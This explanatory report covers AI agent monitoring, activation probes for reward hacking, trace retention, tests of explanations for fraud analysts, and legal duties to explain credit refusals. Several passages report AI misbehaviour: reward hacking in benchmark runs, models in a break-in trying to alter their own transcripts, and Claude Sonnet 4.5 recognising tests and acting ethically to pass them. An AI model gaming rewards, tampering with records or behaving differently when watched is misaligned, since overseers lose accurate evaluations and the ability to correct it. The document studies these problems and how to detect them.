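The highest score also misses a series of mildly suspicious steps. A running total can catch these:

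S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + s(t) − k)

Here s(t) is the score at step t, and k is an allowance subtracted from each score so that ordinary steps don't accumulate. If k is 0.4 and each step scores 0.6, the total grows by 0.2 per step and reaches 1.0 after five steps, although no single score would look alarming.

Adding up the risk of each step still fails when every step is harmless by itself. Looking up an account, changing its phone number and sending money are all routine, but together they may be a theft. *NEXUS* (2026) tested a safety system for agents on 120 sessions, 95 of which became unsafe through a combination of steps. The system caught none of the 95 when it judged each turn separately, but caught all of them when it kept a record of what data the agent had exposed, which permissions it had gained, how often it had tried something unsafe and how much it had spent. The team wrote the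 sessions itself, so real attacks could be less tidy. The system raised no false alarms on the other 25 sessions, but with so small a sample, the true false positive rate could still be about 11%.

### Goodfire's monitors for reward hacking

In its September 2026 study of reward hacking, Goodfire tested three large open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. The study's examples include copying a memorised solution despite instructions to solve the problem, but also reasoning about hidden tests, which is less serious, so the range does not measure outright cheating.

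To build the probe, they started with simple synthetic examples of code. They averaged the activations for each of two contrasting groups and subtracted one average from the other:

d = mean(x | hacking) − mean(x | no hacking)

The score d·x is high when activations resemble those from the hacking examples. To see what the direction represents, the team searched internet text for the highest-scoring passages. One described computers designed to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use, which suggests that the direction represents a general idea of gaming a measure and not just a quirk of the code.

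Goodfire reports that the probes work "quite effectively" on tasks unlike their training examples and catch cases that a model reading the chain of thought misses. It also argues that using a second language model to judge every run would be slow and prohibitively expensive, whereas probes can work in real time. With probes, a company could pause a run while the agent is still cheating.

How well this would work in a product depends on how often runs there involve hacking. If a monitor catches 95% of hacking runs and flags 20% of honest ones, about 95% of its alarms are correct when 80% of runs involve hacking, but fewer than 5% are correct when only 1% do. The probes also need white-box access, and a company would have to recheck them after each round of training, which is when Goodfire most wants to use them. Goodfire sells an interpretability platform and would benefit if developers adopted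 such monitors, so an independent test on ordinary commercial tasks would be valuable.

### Keeping traces and activations

Goodfire notes that a recent Anthropic investigation of cybersecurity incidents involved 481 million transcripts. Such an investigation requires stored records, and the agents must not have access to them, because according to Goodfire, models involved in the Hugging Face break-in tried to alter their own transcripts.

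But a complete trace of the loan request contains the customer's questions, income and payment history. Deleting the text and keeping the activations would not make the record anonymous, because Rakuten's probes located names and addresses from activations. Munigety describes newer systems in which one language model describes an activation in words and another reconstructs the activation from that description. These descriptions can reveal a customer's private details, and they can also include false ones.

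Some customers buy services that keep no logs. A provider can still run a probe on their requests and immediately discard the activations, but it cannot later investigate a complaint, look for attacks that the probe missed, or test a new probe on the same traffic. A monitor that works across a session needs at least temporary memory, and it would have no record of the earlier session if an attacker returned the next day.

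The bank can keep the full trace under its own access rules, while the developer stores only versions, thresholds and scores. The developer could also keep a hash of each prompt, a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. If a customer complained, the bank could supply its copy of the prompt and the developer could use the hash to confirm that the model had received the same text. Even this reduced record can be sensitive, since a high score on a fraud probe is information about a person. The developer can realign its probes using public or synthetic prompts instead of customer data, though these may not resemble what customers write.

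## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

An explanation can be correct, fast and up to date and still not help its reader. The bank could tell a refused applicant that missed payments lowered their score by 39 points, and the applicant might not know what to do about it. A fraud analyst could read the same kind of explanation next to a suspicious payment and make the decision they would have made anyway. To find out whether an explanation helps, a company has to compare how people act with and without it.

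### Who reads the explanations

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanations and who described what they hoped to gain from them. The other 30 or so described how their organisations used explanations. Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that develops good practice for AI, so they were probably more interested in transparency than the average company.

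Even in this group, the main readers were the engineers who built the models, and they used explanations to look for mistakes before release. One company that analyses video of drivers, for example, found that its detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people tend to raise their cheeks when they smile. Of the eight uses of explanations that Bhatt and colleagues list, five had engineers as readers and three had loan officers, risk analysts or content moderators. None were for the person affected. The organisations judged the explanations by mathematical criteria, such as whether the credits added up to the model's output, and not by their effect on anyone's decisions.

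Explanations did not reach customers because they often conflicted with experts' judgement, and some took too long to compute or risked exposing private data. For example, an insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow and tended to pick out highly unusual customers instead of ones similar to the driver.

*Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports on a follow-up workshop with 33 engineers, designers, lawyers and policymakers. Participants worried that explanations would benefit some people more than others. If software explained why it had rejected a rental application, brokers could use the explanation to improve the next one, while applicants unfamiliar with the system might keep getting rejected. Participants also wanted explanations to show how certain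 the model was. One warned that front-line officials lose faith in a model if they cannot override it. These are experts' expectations rather than measurements, and the participants themselves called for rigorous tests with people.

Later research suggests that only part of this has changed. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. It found that companies now use more toolkits and guidelines for responsible AI and have begun to involve end users and outside experts, though often with difficulty. The evidence comes mostly from practitioners describing their own work, since 106 of the studies used interviews and only two used controlled experiments.

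Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who work on explanations for language software, about two-thirds of them in industry. 73% of them were dissatisfied with the methods they used, and one of their main difficulties was judging the quality of an explanation. The sample is small, and it is self-selected because only 15 of the 94 people contacted took part. For users outside the company, Nguyen (2024), in *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated*, cites a study in which over 30% could not understand explanations well enough to use them in fairly simple tasks. None of this work repeats the 2020 interviews, so it is unclear how far the audience for explanations has shifted from engineers to customers.

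### Three levels of evaluation

Companies can test explanations in cheaper ways than by observing customers or staff at work. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels:

| Level | Who takes part | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | Software checks how few features an explanation needs |
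| Human-grounded | Ordinary people with a simplified task | Volunteers read an explanation and predict the credit model's decision |
| Application-grounded | Real users doing their real job | Fraud analysts review payments with and without explanations |

Most tests of feature attribution described earlier, such as deleting the highest-ranked words, are functionally grounded. They can show that an explanation is unfaithful, but not that a faithful one is useful. Human-grounded tests also include asking people which of two explanations is better, or what would have to change for the model to reach a different decision. For application-grounded tests, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend also comparing the explanations with ones written by people.

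The cheaper tests are useful substitutes only if their results predict what happens in the real job. Doshi-Velez and Kim call for research on when that is true. They suggest that which explanations work will depend on the reader's expertise and available time. For example, a doctor at a bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist may have days to study one.

### How a simplified task can mislead

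In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results on a simplified task predict results on a real one. They showed people 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a given share of each meal's nutrients, and it was wrong a quarter of the time. One kind of explanation showed four photographs of meals the AI classed as similar. The other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised.

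In the simplified task, 183 online participants used explanations, in the form of example photographs or ingredient lists, to predict the AI's answer. They were right 64% of the time with either kind, but 58% trusted the AI with example photographs more and 62% preferred it. In the other experiment, 102 participants judged the meals themselves. Of those who saw explanations, 65% trusted the AI with ingredient lists more and 63% preferred it. A company that had tested only the simplified task would have expected users to prefer the example photographs.

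The participants' preferences were also a poor guide to their performance. When the AI was wrong, they gave the right answer 63% of the time with example photographs but only 48% of the time with the ingredient lists they preferred. The photographs may have made its mistakes easier to notice. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the example photographs did not match the meal.

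Buçinca and colleagues think the preferences reversed because the two tasks demand different amounts of attention. People have to study an explanation to predict an AI's answer from it, but they can judge a meal while barely reading the explanation. A small follow-up study supports this idea. When 11 people judged the meals while thinking aloud, which forced them to pay attention, eight preferred the example photographs. The team repeated both online experiments and got the same main results. However, the participants were paid online workers judging fat content, which is very different from a professional reviewing loans or payments.

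### Two experiments with fraud analysts

Two later experiments used professionals, real data and a model already in use. Both involved the same three fraud analysts, who review payments to an online retailer. The retailer's model gives each payment a risk score, and software approves most low-scoring payments and rejects high-scoring ones. The analysts decide the cases in between, where the model is least certain.

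Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave the analysts 1,300 past payments in three stages. For the first 200, the analysts saw only the payment's details and history. For the next 200, they also saw the model's score. For the last 900, they also saw the six features that had most influenced the score, according to LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for tree models. Each method explained 300 payments.

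| Information shown | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Legitimate payments rejected | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 s |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 s |

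The score made the analysts faster but less accurate, and the explanations seemed to restore much of the lost accuracy. However, the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant, and accuracy never returned to the level the analysts reached with only the payment data.

Jesus and colleagues chose the payments so that half were fraudulent, compared with 15% of the payments the analysts normally review. This difference is enough to change the accuracy ranking. If the analysts had caught fraud and rejected legitimate payments at the same rates with 15% fraud, their accuracy would have been about 77% with payment data only, 79% with SHAP and 80% with LIME.

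Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), four of whom had worked on the first study, brought the experiment closer to the analysts' job in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. They kept the real fraud rate of 15% and used 500 payments in each of seven conditions. The analysts could now escalate difficult cases to a senior colleague, as they do at work. Two conditions used fake explanations. One showed randomly picked features, and the other showed irrelevant details, such as the seconds in the time of the payment.

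The team also measured money. Their main measure was the revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions, as a share of what it would earn if every decision were right:

revenue lost = Σ (cost of each wrong decision) / Σ (value of each legitimate payment)

A legitimate payment of $100 counts as $400, because the retailer expects $300 in later purchases from the same customer. Rejecting it costs $80 on average, because there is a 50% chance of losing the $100 sale and a 10% chance of losing the $300 in later purchases. Approving a fraudulent payment of $100 costs $300, which covers the goods, the fees and the risk of attracting more fraud. The team based these figures partly on the retailer's data and partly on the analysts' estimates.

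| Information shown | Revenue lost | Average time | Accuracy | Cases escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 9.5% | 79.2 s | 76.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 s | 82.2% | 2.2% |
| Data, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 s | 81.9% | 3.2% |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 s | 80.9% | 2.8% |
| Data, score and LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 s | 83.2% | 2.6% |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% | 1.2% |
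| Data, score and irrelevant details | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% | 1.6% |

This time the score made the analysts faster and more accurate, although it did not significantly reduce the revenue lost. About 22 of the 28 seconds saved per case came from escalating 3.7 fewer cases in every hundred, because each escalation counts as an extra ten minutes. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy or revenue, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. The fake explanations did about as well as the real ones.

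Accuracy is a poor guide here, as it is with rare attacks. Someone who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition, but would lose about 13% of the revenue if fraudulent and legitimate payments were similar in size.

The explanations did make the analysts more confident. They were sure of their decision in 24% of cases with the score alone and in 36% with LIME. However, the retailer lost the most revenue with LIME, though the difference was not significant. In the first study, the same analysts had given LIME the worst ratings for helping them decide quickly. If the retailer had relied on the analysts' opinions, it might have rejected LIME after the first study and adopted it after the second.

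Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the explanations failed to help because the analysts already looked at the same signals as the model and so learned little from the extra reading. In interviews, one analyst described ignoring explanations that did not make sense, while another checked them carefully. The analysts wanted to know how accurate similar explanations had been in the past, and one suggested putting all the important information in a single window. A different kind of explanation might therefore have worked better.

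This is strong evidence against adding a list of features to this particular screen, but weak evidence about explanations in general. The study had only three analysts, who received no feedback that might have helped them learn to use the explanations. They also saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice could account for some of the differences in speed. Each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent payments. The analysts caught 49% of them with the score alone and 38% with SHAP, a difference of about eight payments that could easily be due to chance. Because the team changed several things at once, the two studies do not show which change mattered most.

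### When people accept wrong answers

An explanation does harm if it persuades people to accept an output they would otherwise have questioned, which researchers call over-reliance. In the experiment with meals, every question had two possible answers, so anyone who answered wrongly when the AI was wrong had accepted its mistake. When the AI was wrong, people accepted its mistake 52% of the time with ingredient lists and 37% of the time with example photographs. The published results do not compare these rates with the rate for AI answers that had no explanation, so they show that the type of explanation affects over-reliance, but not whether adding one makes it worse.

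Buçinca and colleagues also cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when misleading explanations hid its bias as when truthful ones revealed it. This is direct evidence that an explanation can mislead, although the experiment measured trust and not people's later decisions.

Other results are more favourable to explanations. In the experiment with meals, participants were right 46% of the time without the AI, 68% with its answers and 74% with answers and explanations. But the AI alone was right 75% of the time, so participants who saw explanations would have done about as well by accepting every answer. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which five anaesthetists were better at anticipating dangerously low oxygen levels during surgery when they had a model's warnings with SHAP explanations. The study did not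 test the warnings alone, so the explanations may have contributed nothing.

The best type of explanation also depends on how often the AI is right. If it is right with probability a, the reader's overall accuracy is

accuracy = a · (share correct when the AI is right) + (1 − a) · (share correct when the AI is wrong)

People shown example photographs accepted 78% of the AI's right answers and rejected 63% of its wrong ones. With ingredient lists, they accepted 81% and rejected 48%. At these rates, the photographs give higher overall accuracy when the AI is right less than about 83% of the time. Above that, the ingredient lists do slightly better because there are fewer mistakes to catch. This assumes that people would behave the same way with a more reliable AI, and the difference between 78% and 81% was not statistically significant. A company would still choose the photographs if accepting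 a wrong answer cost much more than rejecting a right one.

One remedy is to ask people for their own decision before they see the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues cite work by Green and Chen in which this approach gave the best results of the arrangements tested. People have to think about a case before they have an answer to agree with. The extra step takes time, so it suits a loan officer with a difficult application better than a call-centre employee with a customer on the line.

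These experiments tested lists of features, photographs and ingredients, while the bank's assistant writes its explanations in fluent paragraphs. Readers may find these easier to follow, but a well-written false reason has no visible sign of error, such as a mismatched photograph, so the bank would need its own test. It could give call-centre staff a set of replies, some of which name the wrong reason for a refusal, and count how many wrong reasons staff pass on to customers when they see the assistant's written explanation and when they don't.

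### What to specify before choosing a method

Bhatt and colleagues advise organisations to identify the readers of an explanation, ask them what they need and establish what they will do with it. The experiments suggest being more specific. Before a product team compares SHAP with LIME, or either with a written summary, it should settle five things for each group of readers:

| | Refused applicant | Fraud analyst | Call-centre employee |
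|---|---|---|---|
| Reader's expertise | Usually none | Knows fraud, not the model | Knows the bank's products |
| Decision | Dispute the refusal, change something or apply elsewhere | Approve, reject or escalate a payment | Repeat the assistant's answer or check it |
| Time available | Days | About a minute | Seconds |
| Comparison without the explanation | The shortest notice that the law allows | Payment data and risk score | The assistant's reply alone |
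| Outcome to measure | Errors corrected and later applications approved | Money lost and time per case | Wrong answers passed on to customers |

These choices can rule out a method before anyone builds it. An applicant cannot act on being told that the age of their account strongly affected the decision, so a list of changes that would have led to approval might be more useful. A call-centre employee cannot study a ranking of a hundred words while a customer waits, but might have time to glance at the policy paragraph that an answer is based on.

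The test should include wrong outputs at a realistic rate, because readers who see only correct outputs have no chance to over-rely on them. It should also randomise the order of the conditions and include a fake explanation, to show whether any benefit comes from the content or just from having something to read. Readers should have time to practise and get feedback before the test begins.

Such a test may need more cases than a team expects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of fraud caught, at the usual 5% significance level, the bank would need about 385 fraudulent payments in each condition. If 15% of the reviewed payments are fraudulent, it would need about 2,600 payments per condition, five times as many as Amarasinghe and colleagues used. Reviewing them at a minute each would take about 43 hours per condition, which a team of analysts could spread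 over a few weeks of ordinary work. The bank should also decide in advance what it will do if the explanations make no difference. It could remove them from the analysts' screen and keep them for the engineers who maintain the model.

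## Legal duties to explain, trade secrets and privacy

European data protection law, the EU's AI Act and American credit law can each require a bank to explain why it refused credit, even if no test shows that the explanation helps anyone. Their requirements differ, and a list of SHAP values does not fully satisfy any of them.

### A refused phone contract in Austria

When a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects someone, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives that person the right to express their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about what this phrase required. The main authority is now the Court of Justice of the European Union's 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

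A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment company, had automatically rated her a poor risk. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the rating. Dun & Bradstreet replied that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had. It had given her little more than a score, which suggested that her credit was very good, and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this explanation inadequate in 2019, but Dun & Bradstreet added nothing, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling declined to act.

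CK then went to a second court, which asked an expert what the company should hand over. The expert listed CK's data, the formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the ranges within which that value stays the same. The company would also have to supply scores calculated with the same formula in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's answer.

The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a formula nor a description of every step would meet that standard. However complex the system is, the explanation must let her understand which of her data it used. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual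 explanation, for example "you would have been approved if your income had been $10,000 higher".

A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake, because the regulator or court must weigh the interests in each case.

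A SHAP list shows which data mattered, but an attribution of −39 points does not explain how the bank turned the data into a decision. A counterfactual is closer to the Court's own example. The words "actually applied" also mean that a plausible reason written by the bank's assistant is not an adequate explanation, however clear, if it played no part in the credit model's score.

A company can owe an explanation even if another company made the final decision. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes an earlier ruling that a company's score can count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it.

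### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

The AI Act divides duties between a system's developer, which it calls the provider, and its deployer. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output, and to supply instructions that cover matters such as accuracy and limitations. Bordt, Finck and colleagues studied the draft of Article 13 in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) and concluded that it arguably did not require explanations as computer scientists understand the term.

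Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* lets a person affected by a decision ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include credit assessment. Unlike the GDPR right, it does not require a fully automated decision, so it can apply when a loan officer reads the score and then refuses the loan. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an anonymous guide for deployers, points out that the provider does not answer applicants' requests, but the deployer needs the provider's instructions to answer them. The bank is both provider and deployer of the credit model it built itself.

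No attribution method can describe a system's role in a decision. The bank would have to say, for example, that the model produces a score, that software refuses applications below 610 and that an officer can overrule a refusal. A trace of the request would help the bank confirm that the application followed this process.

The European Union's 2026 Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the requirements for Annex III systems, including Article 13, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone Article 86, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the general application date did not change. The right to an explanation therefore formally applies from 2 August 2026.

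In practice, Article 86 may have little force before December 2027. Under the European Union's amended transitional rule, the Act applies to a high-risk system already in service before the postponed requirements take effect only if its design changes significantly "as from that date". Read literally, the rule means that no system can meet this condition before 2 December 2027. A court might reject that reading, since Article 86 would then cover almost nothing until that date. After that date, replacing a regression formula with a neural network would probably count as a significant change, but it is less clear whether refitting the same formula to newer loans would.

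### Reasons for refusal in American credit law

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle refused credit applicants to reasons. The main version of Regulation B is the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Part 1002*. The Federal Reserve has a parallel version, and its sample refusal notice, reproduced by CustomsMobile, begins with a "Principal Reason(s)" section that lenders must always complete. Lenders can instead tell applicants that they have 60 days to request the reasons.

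A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the lender used information from a credit bureau. If the lender used a credit score, the notice must generally state the score, the range of possible scores and up to four key factors that lowered the score (Federal Reserve Board, 2011).

The CFPB published two circulars on how these duties apply to AI. The first, from 2022, concerned lenders that use complex algorithms in any part of a credit decision, according to the law firm Krieg DeVault. In the second, which CFPB (2024) reprinted in the official register, the agency said that such lenders could not pick reasons from the checklist on a sample form if those reasons were inaccurate, and that AI had no special exemption.

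The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The Act and Regulation B remain, and eCFR's *Part 202—Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* still carried the Federal Reserve's version in July 2026. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) argues that the withdrawal marked a change in the bureau's view of the value of guidance, not its view of the law, and that courts may still find the old analysis persuasive. The centre represents consumers' interests, but guidance never had the force of law, so withdrawing it could not remove the duty to give reasons. Lenders have, however, lost a clear official statement of how their regulator would apply that duty to a complex model.

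| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 86 | US credit law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The company responsible for the automated decision or score | The deployer | The lender |
| What the person receives | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The principal reasons, plus the score, its range and key factors if the lender used a credit score |
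| Closest technical output | A counterfactual and a list of the data used | A trace of the decision and its main reasons | A ranked attribution list, put into words |

### From an attribution list to a notice

Suppose the bank's credit model adds up points for each factor, and the bank approves scores of 610 or more. One applicant scores 572, compared with 600 for the average applicant and 639 for the typical approved applicant. The table shows this applicant's attributions against each of those two baselines.

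| Factor and points | Applicant | Average applicant | Credit against average | Typical approved applicant | Credit against approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in two years (−15 each) | 3 | 0.4 | −39 | 0.2 | −42 |
| Share of credit limit in use (−0.4 per percentage point) | 85% | 50% | −14 | 40% | −18 |
| Age of newest account (+0.5 per month) | 4 months | 22 months | −9 | 24 months | −10 |
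| Credit applications in six months (−4 each) | 4 | 2 | −8 | 1 | −12 |
| Income (+1 per $1,000) | $55,000 | $40,000 | +15 | $62,000 | −7 |
| Employment (+4 per year) | 8 years | 5.25 years | +11 | 6 years | +8 |
| Time as a customer (+2 per year) | 14 years | 6 years | +16 | 7 years | +14 |
| Total | | | −28 | | −67 |

The bank first has to choose whom to compare the applicant with. This person's income counts in their favour relative to the average applicant, but against them relative to the typical approved applicant. Although both figures are correct, only the second could support a statement that low income contributed to the refusal.

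The bank also has to decide which factors to group together. It could combine a new account and several recent applications as "recent attempts to obtain credit", with a total contribution of −17 or −22. This combined factor would rank second, above credit use, and leave room for a fourth reason. If the applicant is compared with the typical approved applicant, that reason would be income. The bank's choice of grouping can therefore determine whether income appears on a list of four reasons.

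Then someone has to write the reasons in words. "Credit history" would cover several factors and tell the applicant very little. A more specific notice might give these reasons:

- You missed three payments in the past two years.
- You are using 85% of your available credit.
- You made four applications for credit in the past six months.
- You opened your newest account four months ago.

Missed payments come first whichever comparison or grouping the bank uses, so the bank has discretion only over the smaller reasons. If the model were more complex, using other attribution methods could add to the disagreement over the reasons. The bank should build the notice directly from the credit model's output and not let the assistant compose the reasons freely.

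A counterfactual explanation could look quite different. The applicant needs 38 more points to reach 610. With no missed payments, the score would be 617. With 30% of the credit limit in use and no recent applications, it would be exactly 610. With an income of $93,000, it would also be 610. All three statements are true, but the second is the most useful because the applicant might manage it within six months, while missed payments count for two years. A bank that wanted to discourage the applicant from reapplying could truthfully mention only the income.

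### What an explanation gives away

An exact attribution list can reveal the formula behind it. Suppose a competitor knows that the bank's formula is linear and sees that three missed payments have a credit of −39, while one has a credit of −9. The difference is 30 points for two payments, so each missed payment lowers the score by 15 points. Solving −39 = −15 × (3 − average) gives an average of 0.4. Two applications that differ in every row would reveal all seven weights and averages. With scores alone, the competitor would need eight applications to find the seven weights and the constant.

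Counterfactuals can speed up copying too. A competitor who saw only approvals and refusals would need seven applications to find the income required for approval to the nearest $1,000 within a $128,000 range, because each answer halves the range. A counterfactual gives the same figure after one application. A complex model is harder to copy, since each explanation describes its behaviour only near one case, but an online calculator that answers thousands of hypothetical applications could still reveal a great deal about it.

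These calculations do not justify withholding explanations altogether. A notice that gives four reasons in words reveals far less than exact credits for every factor, and real applicants rarely apply thousands of times. A bank can also round its figures and limit the number of hypothetical questions it answers. Sometimes the leak is useful to the public. Bordt and colleagues describe how applicants could pool their decisions and explanations to examine a system that none of them could test alone.

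Explanations can also expose other customers. Suppose the bank calculates its average income from 100 customers and then adds one more, which raises the average from $40,000 to $40,300. Anyone who knows both averages can work out the new customer's income:

101 × $40,300 − 100 × $40,000 = $70,300

For an applicant with an income of $55,000, the income credit would fall from +15.0 to +14.7. Rounding to whole points would hide this change, a larger comparison group would make it smaller, and a fixed comparison group would prevent it.

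Explanations that show similar past customers carry a more direct risk. Someone could enter a neighbour's details and look for an exact match among the training records. A match would reveal that the neighbour's data was used to train the model, and perhaps whether the neighbour had repaid a loan. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the expert's proposed list of scores raised a similar problem, because CK might have needed to see other people's data to check her explanation.

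### Applicants who act on a disclosed rule

Companies often worry that applicants will game a rule once they know it. This harms a bank if applicants raise their scores without lowering their risk of default.

Suppose a bank finds that 400 of 1,000 applicants list a landline, and that 2% of them default, compared with 10% of the other 600. It approves only applicants with landlines. If it discloses this rule, 300 of the others might get a landline without becoming more likely to repay. The bank would then approve 700 people, and 5.4% of them would default, up from 2%.

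If the rule rewarded punctual payments instead, 300 people might start paying their bills on time. If their default rate then fell to 4%, the 700 approved applicants would have a default rate of 2.9%. Disclosure would benefit both the bank, which would gain 300 customers at only slightly higher risk, and those customers, who would get loans they could not get before.

Applicants can change many factors either by lowering their actual risk or by only appearing to. An applicant might pay off a credit card permanently, which probably lowers the risk, or borrow from a relative to clear the balance for a week. The bank could use the average balance over several months, which is harder to manipulate. Fraud rules are different, because a thief who learns which payments trigger a review can avoid them and keep stealing. The case for showing details only to a court or regulator is therefore much stronger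 for fraud rules.

### Explanations from an opponent

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative contexts, such as engineers explaining a model to themselves to find its faults, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refusal when it may want to avoid a complaint. They argue that after-the-fact explanations of complex models are unsuitable for adversarial contexts. A person can use an explanation to contest a decision or do better next time only if the explanation is true. But complex models have no single true reason for a decision, so a company can choose among several plausible explanations, and nobody can prove it chose the wrong one.

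In their experiments on the German loan data, a typical complex model had more than 100 counterfactual explanations to choose from for each applicant. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for a model made of decision trees also worked for a logistic regression model trained on the same data. On a medical dataset, two models agreed on 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when their predictions matched. A company could therefore influence its explanations by choosing a different model of similar accuracy. In a constructed example, changing the group of people used for comparison moved almost all of the credit from one feature to the other.

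Bordt and colleagues also doubt that checking the explanations would help. An examiner can compare explanations with the model's behaviour only by running the model on chosen inputs. They argue that an examiner with this access should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly.

The argument is persuasive for an applicant who suspects discrimination. A bank has no reason to choose an explanation that reveals discrimination. A list of the applicant's missed payments would not show whether the bank was more lenient with other people who had the same record. The argument is weaker for ordinary errors. An applicant who is told "you missed three payments" but has missed none can correct the record without knowing anything about the model. Applicants cannot run the model, so the explanation is not redundant for them.

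The bank's discretion also has limits. In the worked example of a refusal, missed payments stay at the top of the list whichever comparison or grouping the bank chooses. A bank can also choose which counterfactual to report, but a regulator can check whether it is true by changing the application and running the model again.

### Testing, confidential disclosure and simpler models

Independent testing is the most direct response to this criticism. Bordt and colleagues suggest that an examiner use an independent dataset to calculate measures of fairness. One such measure, demographic parity, compares approval rates between groups. Another, equal opportunity, compares the groups' approval rates only among people who would repay their loans. If the bank approved 80% of reliable borrowers in one group and 60% in another, the examiner would have evidence of a problem that individual explanations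 were unlikely to reveal. Bordt and colleagues accept that researchers still need to establish what an examiner can learn from running a model without seeing its code. Such a test also does not show why a particular applicant failed, so it can supplement an individual explanation but not replace it.

The procedure in Dun & Bradstreet Austria deals with secrecy by letting a court or regulator inspect a formula that the company does not want competitors to see. The court or regulator can then check whether the explanation matches the method the company used, which the second Austrian court doubted in CK's case. But even full access would not settle which of two accurate explanations is the correct one. The procedure is also too slow for most refused borrowers. In CK's case, which concerned a €10 monthly contract, more than five years passed between the 2019 ruling in CK's favour and the Court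 of Justice's judgment.

A lender could also use a model simple enough to justify directly, such as a short table of points. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but know of no research that tests this when the two sides have opposing interests. The formula in the worked refusal was already this simple, yet the bank could still change the sign of the income credit and the order of the reasons. With a published table, the applicant could at least recalculate the score. The bank could limit its remaining discretion by fixing the comparison group, the grouping of factors and the wording of each reason, and filing them with its regulator, before it refuses anyone.

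## Analysis before release, interpretable design and the dispute over research priorities

A developer can avoid many of the problems of live products by studying a model before releasing it. Researchers have the weights, can choose the prompts, and can spend days on a single odd reply. Anthropic does this with its Claude models and reports the results in system cards, the documents it publishes with each release.

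### Internal analysis in Anthropic's system cards

In 2025, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

Anthropic's researchers responded with steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs. The method that worked best needed only one pair of contrasting prompts. Subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for the other gives a direction v that stands for "this is a test", and the software then removes some of that direction from the model's activations x:

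x(steered) = x − α·v

where α sets the strength. With the direction removed, the model misbehaved in roughly 8% of cases. The true rate could be higher, because steering only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. It could also be lower, since disturbing the activations may cause misbehaviour by itself. One check is to subtract random directions of the same length and see whether the rate rises just as much. The analysis corrected a falsely reassuring result, but Anthropic still released the model.

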